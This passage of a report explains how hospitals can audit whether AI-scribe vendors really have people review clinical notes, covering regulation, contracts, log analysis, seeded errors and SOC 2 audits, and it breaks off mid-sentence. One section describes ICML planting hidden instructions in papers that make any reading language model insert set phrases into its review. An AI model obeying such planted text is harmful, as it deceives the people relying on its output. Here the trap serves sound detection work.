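ONC has abolished the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC proposed this in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the source attributes, effective 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC relied on developers' accounts that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes.

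The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the cards, and the American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could undermine clinicians' trust. The cards are most useful to the few people who choose and monitor a hospital's software, and they might need to read one only once a year. ONC may be right that doctors ignored the cards, but a count of how many clinicians opened them is weak evidence of whether this smaller group found them useful.

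Hospitals and clinicians also objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, hospitals will have to ask for this information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports warnings that vendors could start charging extra for the features ONC no longer requires. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these features already, and that a separate charge would at least show customers the cost.

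The rule never covered the vendor's reviewers, so a hospital worried that a vendor has secretly automated its review loses less than it might seem. But the rule did give hospitals a standard form, and regulators could have added a question about reviewers to it.

#### Voluntary guidance

The Coalition for Health AI, an American non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes a voluntary model card. The card covers a tool's intended use, known risks, development data and test results. A vendor could describe its human review there, but the card has no field specifically for it.

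The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up their own oversight of AI, find out how vendors tested their products, and keep monitoring the tools in use. A hospital that follows this advice might well discover how its vendor reviews notes, but the guidance doesn't specifically address this.

In the Canadian documents that Atiku studied, Ontario's approach to vendors emphasises technical assurance, Saskatchewan's emphasises legal terms, and Manitoba's relies on a list of pre-qualified vendors. None of the measures he describes covers whether the vendor's own staff read the notes. He points out that assurance about a product doesn't guarantee that a particular note is reliable.

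#### Translation has a clearer standard

ISO 17100, an international standard for translation services, comes closest to what a hospital needs. It requires a reviser, who must be someone other than the translator, to compare the finished translation with the original. The reviser must have the qualifications the standard sets for translators, plus experience in the subject. A company that promises to translate a discharge leaflet under ISO 17100 therefore tells the hospital how many people will work on it, what they must know and which texts the reviser will compare.

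The vendor hasn't said how long the revision will take or how many errors its revisers usually catch. Machine translation that a person then corrects falls under a separate standard, ISO 18587, so a hospital that buys this service shouldn't assume that a second person also revises the text.

Clinical notes seem to have no equivalent standard. A hospital can apply the same idea by requiring in its contract that a person other than the doctor compare every note with the recording.

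### Notice before the review changes

Epstein Becker Green's checklist for healthcare AI contracts recommends that vendors disclose model updates, get the customer's approval for significant changes to the algorithm, and notify the customer if performance gets worse. It doesn't mention the vendor's human reviewers, so a vendor that replaced its scribes with another company's language model could argue that it hadn't changed its own algorithm.

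The contract should therefore require notice of changes to the review itself, such as replacing a person with software, reviewing a smaller share of notes, ending reviewers' access to the recording, hiring a new subcontractor, or letting reviewers use a new AI tool. If the checking is already automated, the vendor should also announce each new version of the checking model and retest its catch rate.

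Gradual changes are easier to miss. Suppose the contract requires notice if the median review time falls by more than 25% from one quarter to the next. A vendor that cuts the time by 10% every quarter never has to give notice, yet after two years a ten-minute review takes 4.3 minutes. The 25% should instead be measured from the time the vendor originally promised. The vendor would then have to tell the hospital in the third quarter, when the median had fallen to 7.3 minutes.

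Notice is of little use if the hospital must accept the change. The contract could let the hospital refuse, pay a lower price or leave without a penalty. Sixty days' notice might be enough to warn the doctors and rearrange their schedules. In an emergency, such as a flu outbreak among the scribes, the vendor could deliver unchecked notes straight away if it marked each one as unchecked.

Vendors may reply that they update their software too often to announce every change. In tests of AI scribes in south-west England, which Atiku cites, suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time" because of regular updates. The Beijing trial avoids this problem by using a single model version, but a commercial vendor may need to correct faults quickly. A reasonable compromise is to log every update to the drafting software, but give advance notice only of major updates and of changes to the review.

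Some vendors might respond to these demands by dropping human review, since "no person checks our notes" is the easiest statement to make accurately. Patients would lose little if the reviewers had only been clicking approval, and doctors would at least know to read more carefully. But patients could be worse off if the review had been good. In the earlier calculation, the errors left in Zhou's notes rose from 21 to 94 when the transcriptionists stopped checking them, even though the doctors knew and checked more carefully themselves.

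A vendor whose reviewers catch most errors can advertise that figure, which gives it a reason to keep them. Reviewers who catch, say, 40% of errors are most at risk of being replaced with automation, because their figure looks poor in a sales document. Yet if a hospital's drafts contain 6,000 clinically significant errors a year, these reviewers correct 2,400 of them. If the review costs $240,000 a year, the hospital pays $100 per corrected error, or about $200 if doctors would have caught half of them anyway. A hospital that insists on reviewers who catch 90% of errors could lose a service worth paying for.

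## How can a customer test whether a person did the review?

A hospital checking its vendor needs to know both whether a person did the review and whether the review was any good. A tired scribe can miss half the errors. If the vendor used an excellent automated reviewer instead, a hospital that tested only the quality of its notes would not notice that no person had read them. Payroll figures and access records help show whether a person did the review. To measure the review's quality, the hospital has to plant errors or have its own experts recheck the notes.

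To run these tests, the hospital needs the right to see staffing figures and subcontractors' invoices, receive the software's draft along with the finished note, keep recordings for a set period, plant errors, and talk to reviewers in private. It should secure these rights before it signs the contract, and they should extend to subcontractors, because the vendor may not hold their records. In *Human review*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations that outsource human review to check that the reviews happen at the right stage and as directed.

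The methods below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

### Does the vendor have enough reviewers?

Suppose a vendor delivers 20,000 notes a day and says that a reviewer spends four minutes on each. That is about 1,333 hours of review a day, so the vendor needs about 167 people reviewing for eight hours each. If breaks and training leave each reviewer six and a half hours for reviewing, the vendor needs about 205.

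The hospital can compare the number of notes with the vendor's payroll. If the vendor handles 20,000 notes a day, forty reviewers working eight hours each have 19,200 minutes between them, or less than a minute per note. The hospital can also check the vendor's invoices. If a subcontractor does all the reviewing for $5,000 a day and its reviewers cost $20 an hour, that pays for 250 hours, or 45 seconds per note.

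The calculation requires the vendor's total volume of notes across all customers. Reviewing one hospital's 500 notes a day takes only about four people, and the vendor could show the same four to every customer.

A large shortfall is hard to explain away. But a full payroll proves little, since 167 people could spend the day clicking approval.

Laboratories that screen cervical smears for cancer already have workload limits. US rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories may not treat that maximum as a target, according to the American Society for Cytotechnology (ASCT, 2012). A supervisor also sets a limit for each person based on that person's performance and reassesses it at least every six months. In New York, a Wadsworth Center (2026) document on revising the state's laboratory standards gives a limit of 80 gynaecological slides in a workday of at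 least eight hours, or one every six minutes in an eight-hour day.

A hospital could put a similar limit in its contract. If the minimum is four minutes a note, a reviewer can check at most 120 notes in an eight-hour shift, so one who signs off 300 has broken the limit. ASCT pointed out that the 100-slide rule dates from before automated screening, and a vendor with good editing tools might likewise argue that its reviewers need less than four minutes. That vendor can promise three minutes instead and show that its reviewers still catch the same share of errors.

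### What do the timestamps show?

The hospital knows when each visit ended and when the note arrived. Unless a scribe was listening live, the review can't have taken longer than the time in between, so notes that regularly arrive 90 seconds after the visit aren't getting a four-minute review. An analyst can check this in an afternoon without asking the vendor for anything.

The analyst can check more closely using the vendor's start and finish times. People usually take longer to review a 40-minute visit than a five-minute one, and they fall behind on a busy Monday morning. If the turnaround is the same at 11 a.m. on Monday as at 3 a.m. on Sunday, software may be doing the work. If hundreds of reviews last exactly six minutes, the vendor may be using a timer. The analyst should also add up each reviewer's times, because nobody can do 14 hours of reviewing in an eight-hour shift.

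Most of these patterns can have innocent explanations. Reviewers in Manila would normally check American notes overnight, a vendor might release notes in batches, and a reviewer might leave a note open during lunch. Dishonest vendors can also fake plausible delays, so timing checks mostly catch the careless ones.

Very short reviews are worth investigating, whatever the cause. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a crowdworker who finishes unusually fast has probably made little effort, whether or not she used a model. A scribe who "reviews" a 20-minute visit in 15 seconds has probably made little effort too.

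### Who opened the recording?

A customer can also compare sign-offs with records of who opened the source. This comparison helped to convict Rajashakher Reddy, who had arranged for his access records to be fabricated. According to the US Department of Justice, he also disposed of computer equipment that the government had asked for.

The hospital should hold the access records itself. It can store the recordings on its own system and have the vendor's reviewers log in to listen. If the vendor has to store them, the hospital can take a copy of the access log every night. If the vendor later rewrote the log, it would no longer match the hospital's copies.

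Each reviewer needs a separate account, because a hospital can't tell who did a review if twenty reviewers share one login. US laboratory rules, published in the eCFR, similarly require laboratories to record who performed each test.

Suppose reviewers signed off 10,000 notes last month, opened the recordings for 9,400 of them, and played at least half of each recording for 3,100. The vendor has to explain the 600 recordings that nobody opened. If the contract promised that reviewers would listen to the whole visit, the vendor also broke that promise on at least 6,900 notes. It may have kept its promise if the contract said only that reviewers would have the recording available.

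Software can also open a recording through a person's account, and a scribe can let a recording play while doing something else. Requiring a new code from the reviewer's phone at each login makes it harder to let a program use the account, but it can't show that anyone was paying attention.

### What do reviewers change?

If the hospital keeps both the draft and the finished note, it can see what each reviewer changed. Suppose about one draft in 20 needs a correction. A careful reviewer would then leave 100 notes in a row unchanged less than 1% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%). A reviewer who leaves that many in a row unchanged every week is probably not reading them, or has been given unusually good drafts. Checking how her colleagues edited similar notes can help the hospital tell which.

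The ICO has suggested this kind of monitoring. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also need to be confident that overriding the AI won't count against them. A vendor that pays reviewers by the note in effect penalises them for making corrections, because each one takes time.

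What the edits change matters as much as how many there are. Changing "pt" to "patient" takes no knowledge of the visit, but adding a symptom that the software left out does. Reviewers who know their edits are being counted may start making trivial ones, so the hospital should count changes to drugs, doses, symptoms and diagnoses separately. The ICO also recommends logging the reasons for overriding an AI decision. For a note, a few words such as "patient said 50, not 15" would be enough, and the hospital can check them against the recording.

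Edits can also suggest that reviewers are using a chatbot. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed model-written answers. Of these, 14 mentioned very similar answers from different workers, and 14 mentioned leftover formatting marks. If five scribes who have never met all rewrite a sentence in the same unusual way, they may have used the same model.

An average across all notes can hide those that got no real review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with one click because the software gave a low score. A scribe might similarly check the note from a complicated visit carefully but approve any note that looks routine without a real check. The hospital should therefore compare edits by type of visit, language and time of day.

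### What do the reviewers say?

Interviewing reviewers is an easy way to find out what they do. The hospital should pick them at random from the access log and talk to them without a manager present. It could ask a scribe to share her screen and work through a note. Asking "What happens when you're forty notes behind?" will probably get a more useful answer than asking "Do you read every note?"

An anonymous survey may reveal more than a technical test. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where researchers judge one another's papers. The organisers had banned some reviewers from using language models at all. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of these reviewers said they had used one. A hidden test had flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban.

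The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts reviews. The survey was voluntary, and the organisers excluded anyone they had already caught, so the true share of rule-breakers could be higher or lower. But many people evidently admitted to rule-breaking that the test had missed. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the rules allowed, and a hospital would want to know about both.

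Reviewers also need a way to report problems between surveys. An outside firm could run a confidential reporting line, with its address on the reviewers' login screen. The contract should forbid retaliation and state that confidentiality agreements don't stop reviewers from telling the hospital how they check its notes. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the hospital should treat them as a reason to examine the logs. Still, a single report that scribes stopped listening to the recordings in May could save the hospital months of statistical analysis.

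### Planting errors safely

A seeded error is a mistake that the hospital plants to see whether the reviewer corrects it. The safest way to plant one is to use an invented patient. Two actors record a consultation, the recording goes to the vendor in the usual way, and the note comes back to a test chart from which no prescription, bill or message can be sent.

With an AI scribe, though, the vendor's software writes the draft. If the draft has no errors, the reviewer has nothing to catch, so an error-free final note doesn't show whether a person reviewed it. The hospital therefore needs to see the draft, or the vendor has to let an outside tester add errors to it before review. Testing is easier when the hospital drafts translations or billing codes itself and sends them out for checking, because it can plant errors without the vendor's help.

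Planting errors in real patients' notes is more realistic but also more dangerous. The hospital would need a strict procedure:

1. A clinician writes each error together with its correction, and leaves urgent notes alone.
2. The hospital's system blocks the note, so that nobody can sign it, bill from it or send it.
3. When the note comes back, someone restores the correct text, whether or not the reviewer caught the error.
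4. A second person counts the notes. If 60 went out and only 59 have been restored, the test stops until someone finds the last one.

New York has a similar safeguard for cervical smears. A laboratory can't release the result of a slide picked for re-examination until it has re-examined the slide and resolved any discrepancies (Wadsworth Center, 2021). A hospital that can't reliably block notes should test with invented patients only.

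Reviewers should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. Telling them is fairer, and it may lead them to read more carefully. That would benefit patients, but the measured catch rate could then be higher than reviewers would achieve without testing.

#### How many errors are enough?

If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance that she misses at least one of n planted errors is

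1 − (1 − m)^n

A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has a 95% chance of missing at least one of 59 (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). That rate is realistic for some kinds of checking. Pharmacy Times (2003) reports that when researchers put errors into simulated pharmacy orders, checkers missed about 5% of them on average.

If the reviewer corrects all 60 planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that her miss rate on errors of this kind is below about 5%. She may still miss some, since a reviewer who misses 2% of them has a 30% chance of a perfect score. The hospital also can't draw conclusions about kinds of errors it didn't plant. If all 60 were wrong doses in English notes, she might still miss most omissions, or most errors in Spanish notes.

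Allowing up to 10 misses works better than requiring a perfect score. A reviewer as good as the transcriptionists in Zhou's study, who missed about 9% of clinically significant errors, would catch all 60 errors only about once in 290 tests, but would miss more than 10 only about 2% of the time. A reviewer who missed 30% of errors would pass only about 1% of the time. The test is too small to separate good reviewers from fairly good ones, because a reviewer who missed 15% would usually pass too.

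#### Good software can pass

A high catch rate doesn't show that a person did the review. In one experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, researchers inserted a flaw into a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Someone who took success on such a test as proof of a human reviewer would have had it backwards. (Reviewing a research paper is much harder than checking a dose against a recording, so scribes should do far better than one in 79.)

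A hospital can learn a little about how the reviewer works by planting errors that only the recording can reveal. For example, if the patient says "fifty milligrams", the tester can change it to "fifteen" in both the transcript and the draft. A reviewer who checks the draft against only the transcript will find no mismatch. A reviewer who corrects the dose has probably used the recording, but speech-recognition software could make the same correction.

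### Having the hospital's own experts check again

Planted errors only include mistakes somebody thought of. To see how the reviewer handles real mistakes, the hospital's experts can compare a random sample of finished notes with the recordings. The experts shouldn't know how long the vendor's reviewer spent on each note or what she changed, because either could influence what they look for.

Pharmacies already recheck samples of approved work. Iowa lets trained technicians do the final check on some prescriptions, but a pharmacist must re-verify a representative sample of each technician's approved prescriptions every quarter, according to the Iowa Legislature's *TPV program quality assurance* (2025). In a study described by Pharmacy Times, pharmacists rechecked 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting pickup and found errors in 4.2%.

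A low number of errors in the finished notes may only mean that the drafts were good. To learn what the reviewer contributed, the experts also have to mark the errors in the drafts. If they find 30 clinically significant errors in the drafts of 150 notes, and nine are still in the finished versions, the reviewer caught 21 of the 30, or 70%. With so few errors, her true catch rate could be from about 51% to 85%. If the hospital repeats this every quarter and gets the same result each time, the range after a year narrows to about 61% to 78%.

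The experts will sometimes disagree or be unable to tell who is right. Misrai and colleagues propose using consultation transcripts to audit clinicians' work, and several of their rules would suit an audit of a vendor. They recommend random sampling stratified by clinical risk, a second reviewer to help settle disagreements, and an "insufficient information" option so that nobody has to guess. They also want the people under audit to be able to contest a finding before anyone records it. For instance, a vendor may correctly object that its scribe left out a symptom because the patient later clarified that she had it last year.

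All this depends on having the audio. If recordings are deleted after 14 days, the hospital has to draw its sample every week or two, even if the experts report only once a quarter.

When a laboratory's quality control fails, the rules in the eCFR require it to re-evaluate all patient results since the last acceptable run. A hospital could likewise recheck all the notes it has received since the vendor last passed a test. If it receives 10,000 notes a month, a failed monthly test puts up to 10,000 notes in doubt, and a failed quarterly test up to 30,000. The hospital can start with a sample, but it has to act on what it finds, because it can no longer claim it had no reason to doubt the review.

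### Can software detect a chatbot's work?

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a model wrote a passage. They are nearly useless for checking whether a person reviewed an AI scribe's notes, because a model wrote the draft. A note that a careful reviewer corrected in two places is still mostly the model's text, so a detector may well label both it and an unreviewed note as AI-written. Detectors could help only where reviewers are supposed to write something themselves, such as a second opinion on a scan.

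Even there, detectors can lead to false accusations. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on more than 50,000 reviews of research papers. The best one, a commercial product called Pangram, identified 98.3% of the reviews written entirely by models. It never flagged a purely human review, though those reviews were old and public, so Pangram may have been trained on them. Of the reviews that a person had written and a model had only polished, it labelled 3.1% as "AI".

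Suppose a chatbot wrote 50 of 1,000 second opinions, and doctors wrote the other 950 and then polished them with a permitted tool. At these rates, Pangram would flag about 49 of the chatbot's opinions and 29 of the doctors', so doctors would have written more than a third of the flagged opinions. A hospital shouldn't accuse anyone on this evidence alone, although a sudden rise in flagged opinions might justify a closer look.

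#### Hidden instructions

ICML used a more reliable trap, which its organisers describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They added hidden text to each paper, telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair being assigned was less than one in ten billion. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 risk of making even one false accusation across all the reviews written under the ban. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people, and a person checked each of those reviews.

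The trap missed most uses of AI. Of the reviewers who were allowed some use of language models, 91.5% said in the survey by Kim and colleagues that they had used one, but the trap flagged only about 2.9% of the group's reviews. Many had probably used a model in ways the trap couldn't catch, such as polishing their own text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone uploads the file and pastes back the answer. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the idea to homework, also does not claim that a missing marker proves the student did the work, since the student could have retyped the question by hand.

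A hospital could hide such an instruction in an invented patient's file. It should never use a real patient's file, because the phrases might end up in that patient's chart. It should also confirm that the vendor hasn't disclosed a software check that would legitimately set off the trap.

#### Do bans work?

Bans on AI tools seem to reduce their use but fall far short of stopping it. ICML randomly assigned some willing reviewers to either a total ban or rules that allowed limited AI help. Pangram classified 48.2% of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the looser rules. The exact percentages are doubtful, given what Saha and colleagues found, but the gap suggests that the ban had an effect.

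The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates. In a separate comparison, the conference accepted 27.0% of papers it had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the looser rules. This suggests that a hospital can learn little about the quality of a vendor's review from the vendor's ban on chatbots. It doesn't show that AI use is harmless, because people broke the rules in both groups and nobody measured whether the decisions were right.

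A hospital may still want a ban to protect patients' privacy. A vendor can enforce the ban better than a conference can, because the vendor controls its reviewers' work computers.

### The reviewer who uses AI and her own judgement

Suppose two scribes use the same approved AI tool to check the same note, but only one of them, Ana, does the review that the hospital was promised. She listens to the recording, corrects a dose, and then asks the tool what she has missed. It flags two possible omissions. She goes back to the recording, adds one to the note, and rejects the other because the patient was talking about her sister. The other scribe, Ben, pastes the draft into the tool and accepts everything it suggests.

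ICML tried to draw this kind of line in its looser rules, which let reviewers use a model to help them understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Of the reviewers under these rules, 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has reviewers disclose their use of a language model and holds them responsible for its output.

Disclosure is a good start for a hospital too, but Ana and Ben could truthfully make the same disclosure. A hospital would do better to require that the reviewer listen and make her own corrections before the tool shows its suggestions, and that the system record which suggestions she accepts. If Ben makes no corrections of his own and accepts every suggestion for a month, the log will show it.

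The hospital can also plant bad suggestions. If the tool proposes 20 changes that the recording contradicts, a reviewer who exercises judgement should reject nearly all of them. The ICO lists a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as one way to make sure that a human reviewer's input is meaningful. Someone has to remove any planted changes that the reviewer accepts.

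Polishing can also cause harm. Saha and colleagues found that a model asked to polish a peer review could add new content, especially if the reviewer also uploaded the paper or didn't tell the model to preserve the meaning. In a clinical note, the added content could be a symptom the patient never had. A reviewer who polishes a note with a model should therefore check it against the recording again.

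### A programme for a mid-sized hospital

Take a hospital that receives 120,000 notes a year and pays $240,000 for human review, as in the earlier contract example. It could run the following programme, assuming 15 minutes for each planted error and 10 minutes for each note that its experts recheck:

| Test | How often | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the vendor's reviewers with its total volume | Twice a year | 8 |
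| Report on timing, access records and edits | Monthly | 48 |
| Private interviews and an anonymous survey | Yearly | 10 |
| 60 planted errors | Quarterly | 60 |
| Expert recheck of 150 notes | Quarterly | 100 |

The total is 226 hours. At $60 an hour, that is about $13,600, or 11 cents a note. This adds a little under 6% to the cost of the review. Setting up the test charts and access logs would cost extra in the first year.

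Before seeing any results, the hospital should decide how it will respond to them. If more than 10 of the 60 planted errors get through, for example, it could warn its doctors that day, ask the vendor for an explanation, and start rechecking notes produced since the last test the reviewers passed. If recordings go unopened but the catch rate is good, patients are in less immediate danger. The hospital should still find out what is doing the checking, because it may be software that the vendor could change at any time.

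A determined vendor could pass every test in the programme by running excellent software through real employees' accounts, with plausible delays, and paying the employees to stay quiet. But it would save little, because it would be paying for both the people and the software. The savings come from cutting staff, which is what the staffing comparison detects best.

### What small clinics can share

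A clinic that receives 5,000 notes a year can't justify the same programme. At $13,600, it would cost $2.70 a note, more than the $2 human review itself costs in the example.

Clinics that use the same vendor can divide the work. If 12 clinics each plant five errors, they have 60 in total. One clinic can do the staffing comparison for everyone, since it concerns the vendor's total volume, and another can interview the reviewers. They can share recordings of invented patients without a privacy problem, though they should keep making new ones in case the vendor learns to recognise the old ones. Their contracts must allow them to share the results.

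A pooled result measures the vendor's average across clinics. If a separate team reviews one clinic's Portuguese notes, the other 11 clinics' results may not reflect that team's work. Each clinic should therefore check its own arrival times, which takes almost no effort, and have a clinician compare perhaps ten finished notes a month with the recordings, which takes about 20 hours a year. Ten notes are too few for a useful error rate, but they could quickly reveal that the vendor has stopped correcting obvious mistakes.

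Small clinics also find it harder to keep an audit independent. Misrai and colleagues say smaller institutions should at least separate the roles and declare conflicts of interest. The partner who chose the vendor shouldn't pick the ten notes, and the doctor who signed a note shouldn't recheck it. Two neighbouring clinics could check each other's notes if their privacy agreements allow it.

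## Can a certificate or an outside audit settle the question?

Many hospitals and clinics would rather rely on an outside auditor than test a vendor themselves. A software vendor is most likely to offer them a SOC 2 report, but a vendor can have a report that finds no problems without employing any human reviewers.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) examination, a certified public accountant evaluates how a company such as a payroll processor looks after its customers' data, as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* explains. The accountant examines the company's controls, the regular procedures it uses to prevent or detect problems, such as closing an employee's account on the day she leaves. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC reports.

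For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. If a vendor promises human review, a Type I report could show at most that the vendor had a sensible plan for reviewing notes, and only a Type II report could show that anyone followed it.

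Even a Type II report covers only what the vendor chose to include. EY's *To the Point* lists the five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory and the rest are optional. The category closest to human review is processing integrity, which concerns whether the system's output is complete and accurate. A vendor that leaves it out can get a clean report on security even if its notes are full of mistakes.

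A vendor that includes processing integrity still doesn't have to list human review as a control. The AICPA's "points of focus" suggest what controls might address, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls needn't address every one. Instead of human review, a scribe vendor might rely on software that confirms each note has all its headings.

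The report can also exclude subcontractors. Under the "carve-out" method, the vendor describes what a subcontractor does, but the auditor doesn't test the subcontractor's controls. This is reasonable when the subcontractor is a large cloud company with its own SOC 2 report. But if the vendor's scribes all work for a subcontractor in Manila, the carve-out excludes the people the hospital is paying for. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests the subcontractor's controls too.

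Many reports also list controls that the auditor assumed the customer would perform. If one of these is "clinicians review every note before signing", the human check in the report is one the hospital is expected to perform itself.

A hospital can answer most of this question from the table in the audit report that lists each control with the auditor's test and result. If human review isn't in the table, the auditor didn't test it. If it is, the hospital should read how the auditor tested it. An auditor who inspected 25 completed checklists has shown only that scribes ticked the boxes for 25 notes, which they could have done without listening to the recordings.

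### ISO 42001 and healthcare schemes

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assessed their risks and arranged to monitor them. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and can omit some of the standard's suggested controls with a justification.

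A vendor could meet this standard whether it kept its scribes or replaced them with software after a careful, well-documented risk assessment, so a hospital can't tell from the certificate which it did. But a certified vendor is more likely to have written down how it checks its notes, and the hospital can ask to see those documents.

Healthcare has its own certification schemes. URAC, an American accreditation body, introduced an accreditation for healthcare AI in 2025, with separate tracks for developers and for organisations that use their products. The Joint Commission said a voluntary certification for healthcare organisations would follow its guidance on AI. HITRUST, which certifies information security, has a scheme for AI systems. These programmes mostly concern governance, security and monitoring, and none appears to certify that a vendor's staff check individual outputs. A hospital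 should ask for the criteria behind any certificate and see whether they explicitly require that check.

### The Delve affair

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. Its founders left MIT in 2023 to build it, and it reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Some of its customers process American patients' health data.

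In March 2026 a former customer of Delve, writing as DeepDelver, accused the company of faking compliance on a large scale (*Delve*, 2026). DeepDelver and other customers had analysed hundreds of draft audit reports from a leaked spreadsheet. DeepDelver also wrote that Delve's founders had started out with a medical AI scribe and turned to compliance after struggling with HIPAA themselves.

#### What the leaked drafts contained

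In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and lists its controls. The auditor must design the tests and write the conclusions. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' part too, and that audit firms signed it without doing the work. Some drafts reportedly contained the test results and the auditor's favourable opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its business.

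DeepDelver found that one sentence, about security software on employees' devices, appeared in 493 of 494 draft reports. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) gives the most widely repeated version of this figure, that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, which is a broader claim than the count supports. A shared sentence in the description of a company's security shows that the drafts came from a template, but not that anyone faked an audit. The spreadsheet also included trial entries with company names such as "sdf", so the 494 drafts may represent fewer than 494 customers.

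The 259 draft Type II reports are more damaging. According to DeepDelver, every one stated that the auditor couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company had a 90% chance of losing no customers in its three months, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the combined chance would be only about 7%.

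All 259 drafts also listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, followed by an unrelated conclusion about security incidents. An auditor who had read that line should have corrected it.

#### Delve's answer

Delve denies the allegations. On 20 March it replied that overlap between reports is expected because many clients adopt the same fixed set of controls, and that its templates are only starting points, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. It also says customers can choose their own auditors, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports. The company has said, "We have never signed an audit report", and compared itself to tax-preparation software, according to a timeline by Infinity Compliance. In April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, The Tech reported.

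The fixed set of controls is a good answer to some of the evidence. For example, it could explain why 321 of 322 public web pages about Delve customers' security listed identical controls, a count that Oliver repeats in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*. It can't explain identical test results, because those should depend on what happened at each company.

Delve could still be right that the auditors reached their own conclusions. An auditor might have received a draft with the conclusions filled in, done the tests anyway, and agreed with the draft. DeepDelver replies that the final reports matched the drafts apart from the signature, and gives a few companies as examples. But matching text can't show what an auditor did before signing. The audit firms' working papers would be better evidence, but they aren't public.

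#### What has happened since

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways", according to The Tech. The removal doesn't show that the allegations are true. Chio, who runs a company that assesses vendors' risks, noted in May that they remained unproven, and no court or regulator seems to have published a finding on them since.

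The AICPA has addressed the wider problem without publicly naming Delve. Before the affair, its magazine warned that an auditor's independence could be in doubt if the software company that referred the client was promising favourable results (Journal of Accountancy). In April, the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) cautioned that business arrangements between auditors and makers of SOC 2 tools can pose significant threats to compliance with its ethics code.

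Firms in the AICPA's programme must have their work peer reviewed once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May the AICPA warned reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, they may need to compare about five, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests (Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). If a reviewer finds that the firm didn't tailor its work to each client, the engagements fail to meet professional standards, and the firm may have to improve its procedures or pay an outsider to review completed engagements.

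#### What this means for a hospital

Suppose a scribe vendor sends a hospital a SOC 2 report that lists human review among the controls, but the auditor signed conclusions that came from a template. Perhaps nobody checked either the scribe's note or the report on the vendor. The hospital might not notice, because a templated report can look normal until someone compares it with others. Rajashakher Reddy's customers were in the same position, since each saw only its own share of his reports.

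A large hospital may have reports from dozens of vendors, so it can make that comparison itself. It should expect similar lists of controls but ask questions if two unrelated vendors' reports contain the same test results, especially with the same grammatical mistake. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, by lawyers who advise companies on privacy, similarly suggests being curious when dozens of organisations all report zero incidents.

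Price can be another clue. After DeepDelver's employer said it would go to a competitor, Delve cut its SOC 2 quote from $13,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour security test included. If the whole $6,000 went to the security test, it would pay for only $30 an hour and leave nothing for either audit. A start-up with investors' money might sell at a loss to win customers, so a low price doesn't prove that nobody did the work, but it is a good reason to ask how many hours the auditor spent.

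### What a useful audit of human review would need

Hospitals don't have to wait for a new certificate. An accountant can examine a specific claim, or can run tests that the vendor and its customers have agreed on and then report the results. But most accountants can't tell whether a missing symptom matters, so the team would also need clinicians.

The scope should name the human review in words that could turn out to be false. For example:

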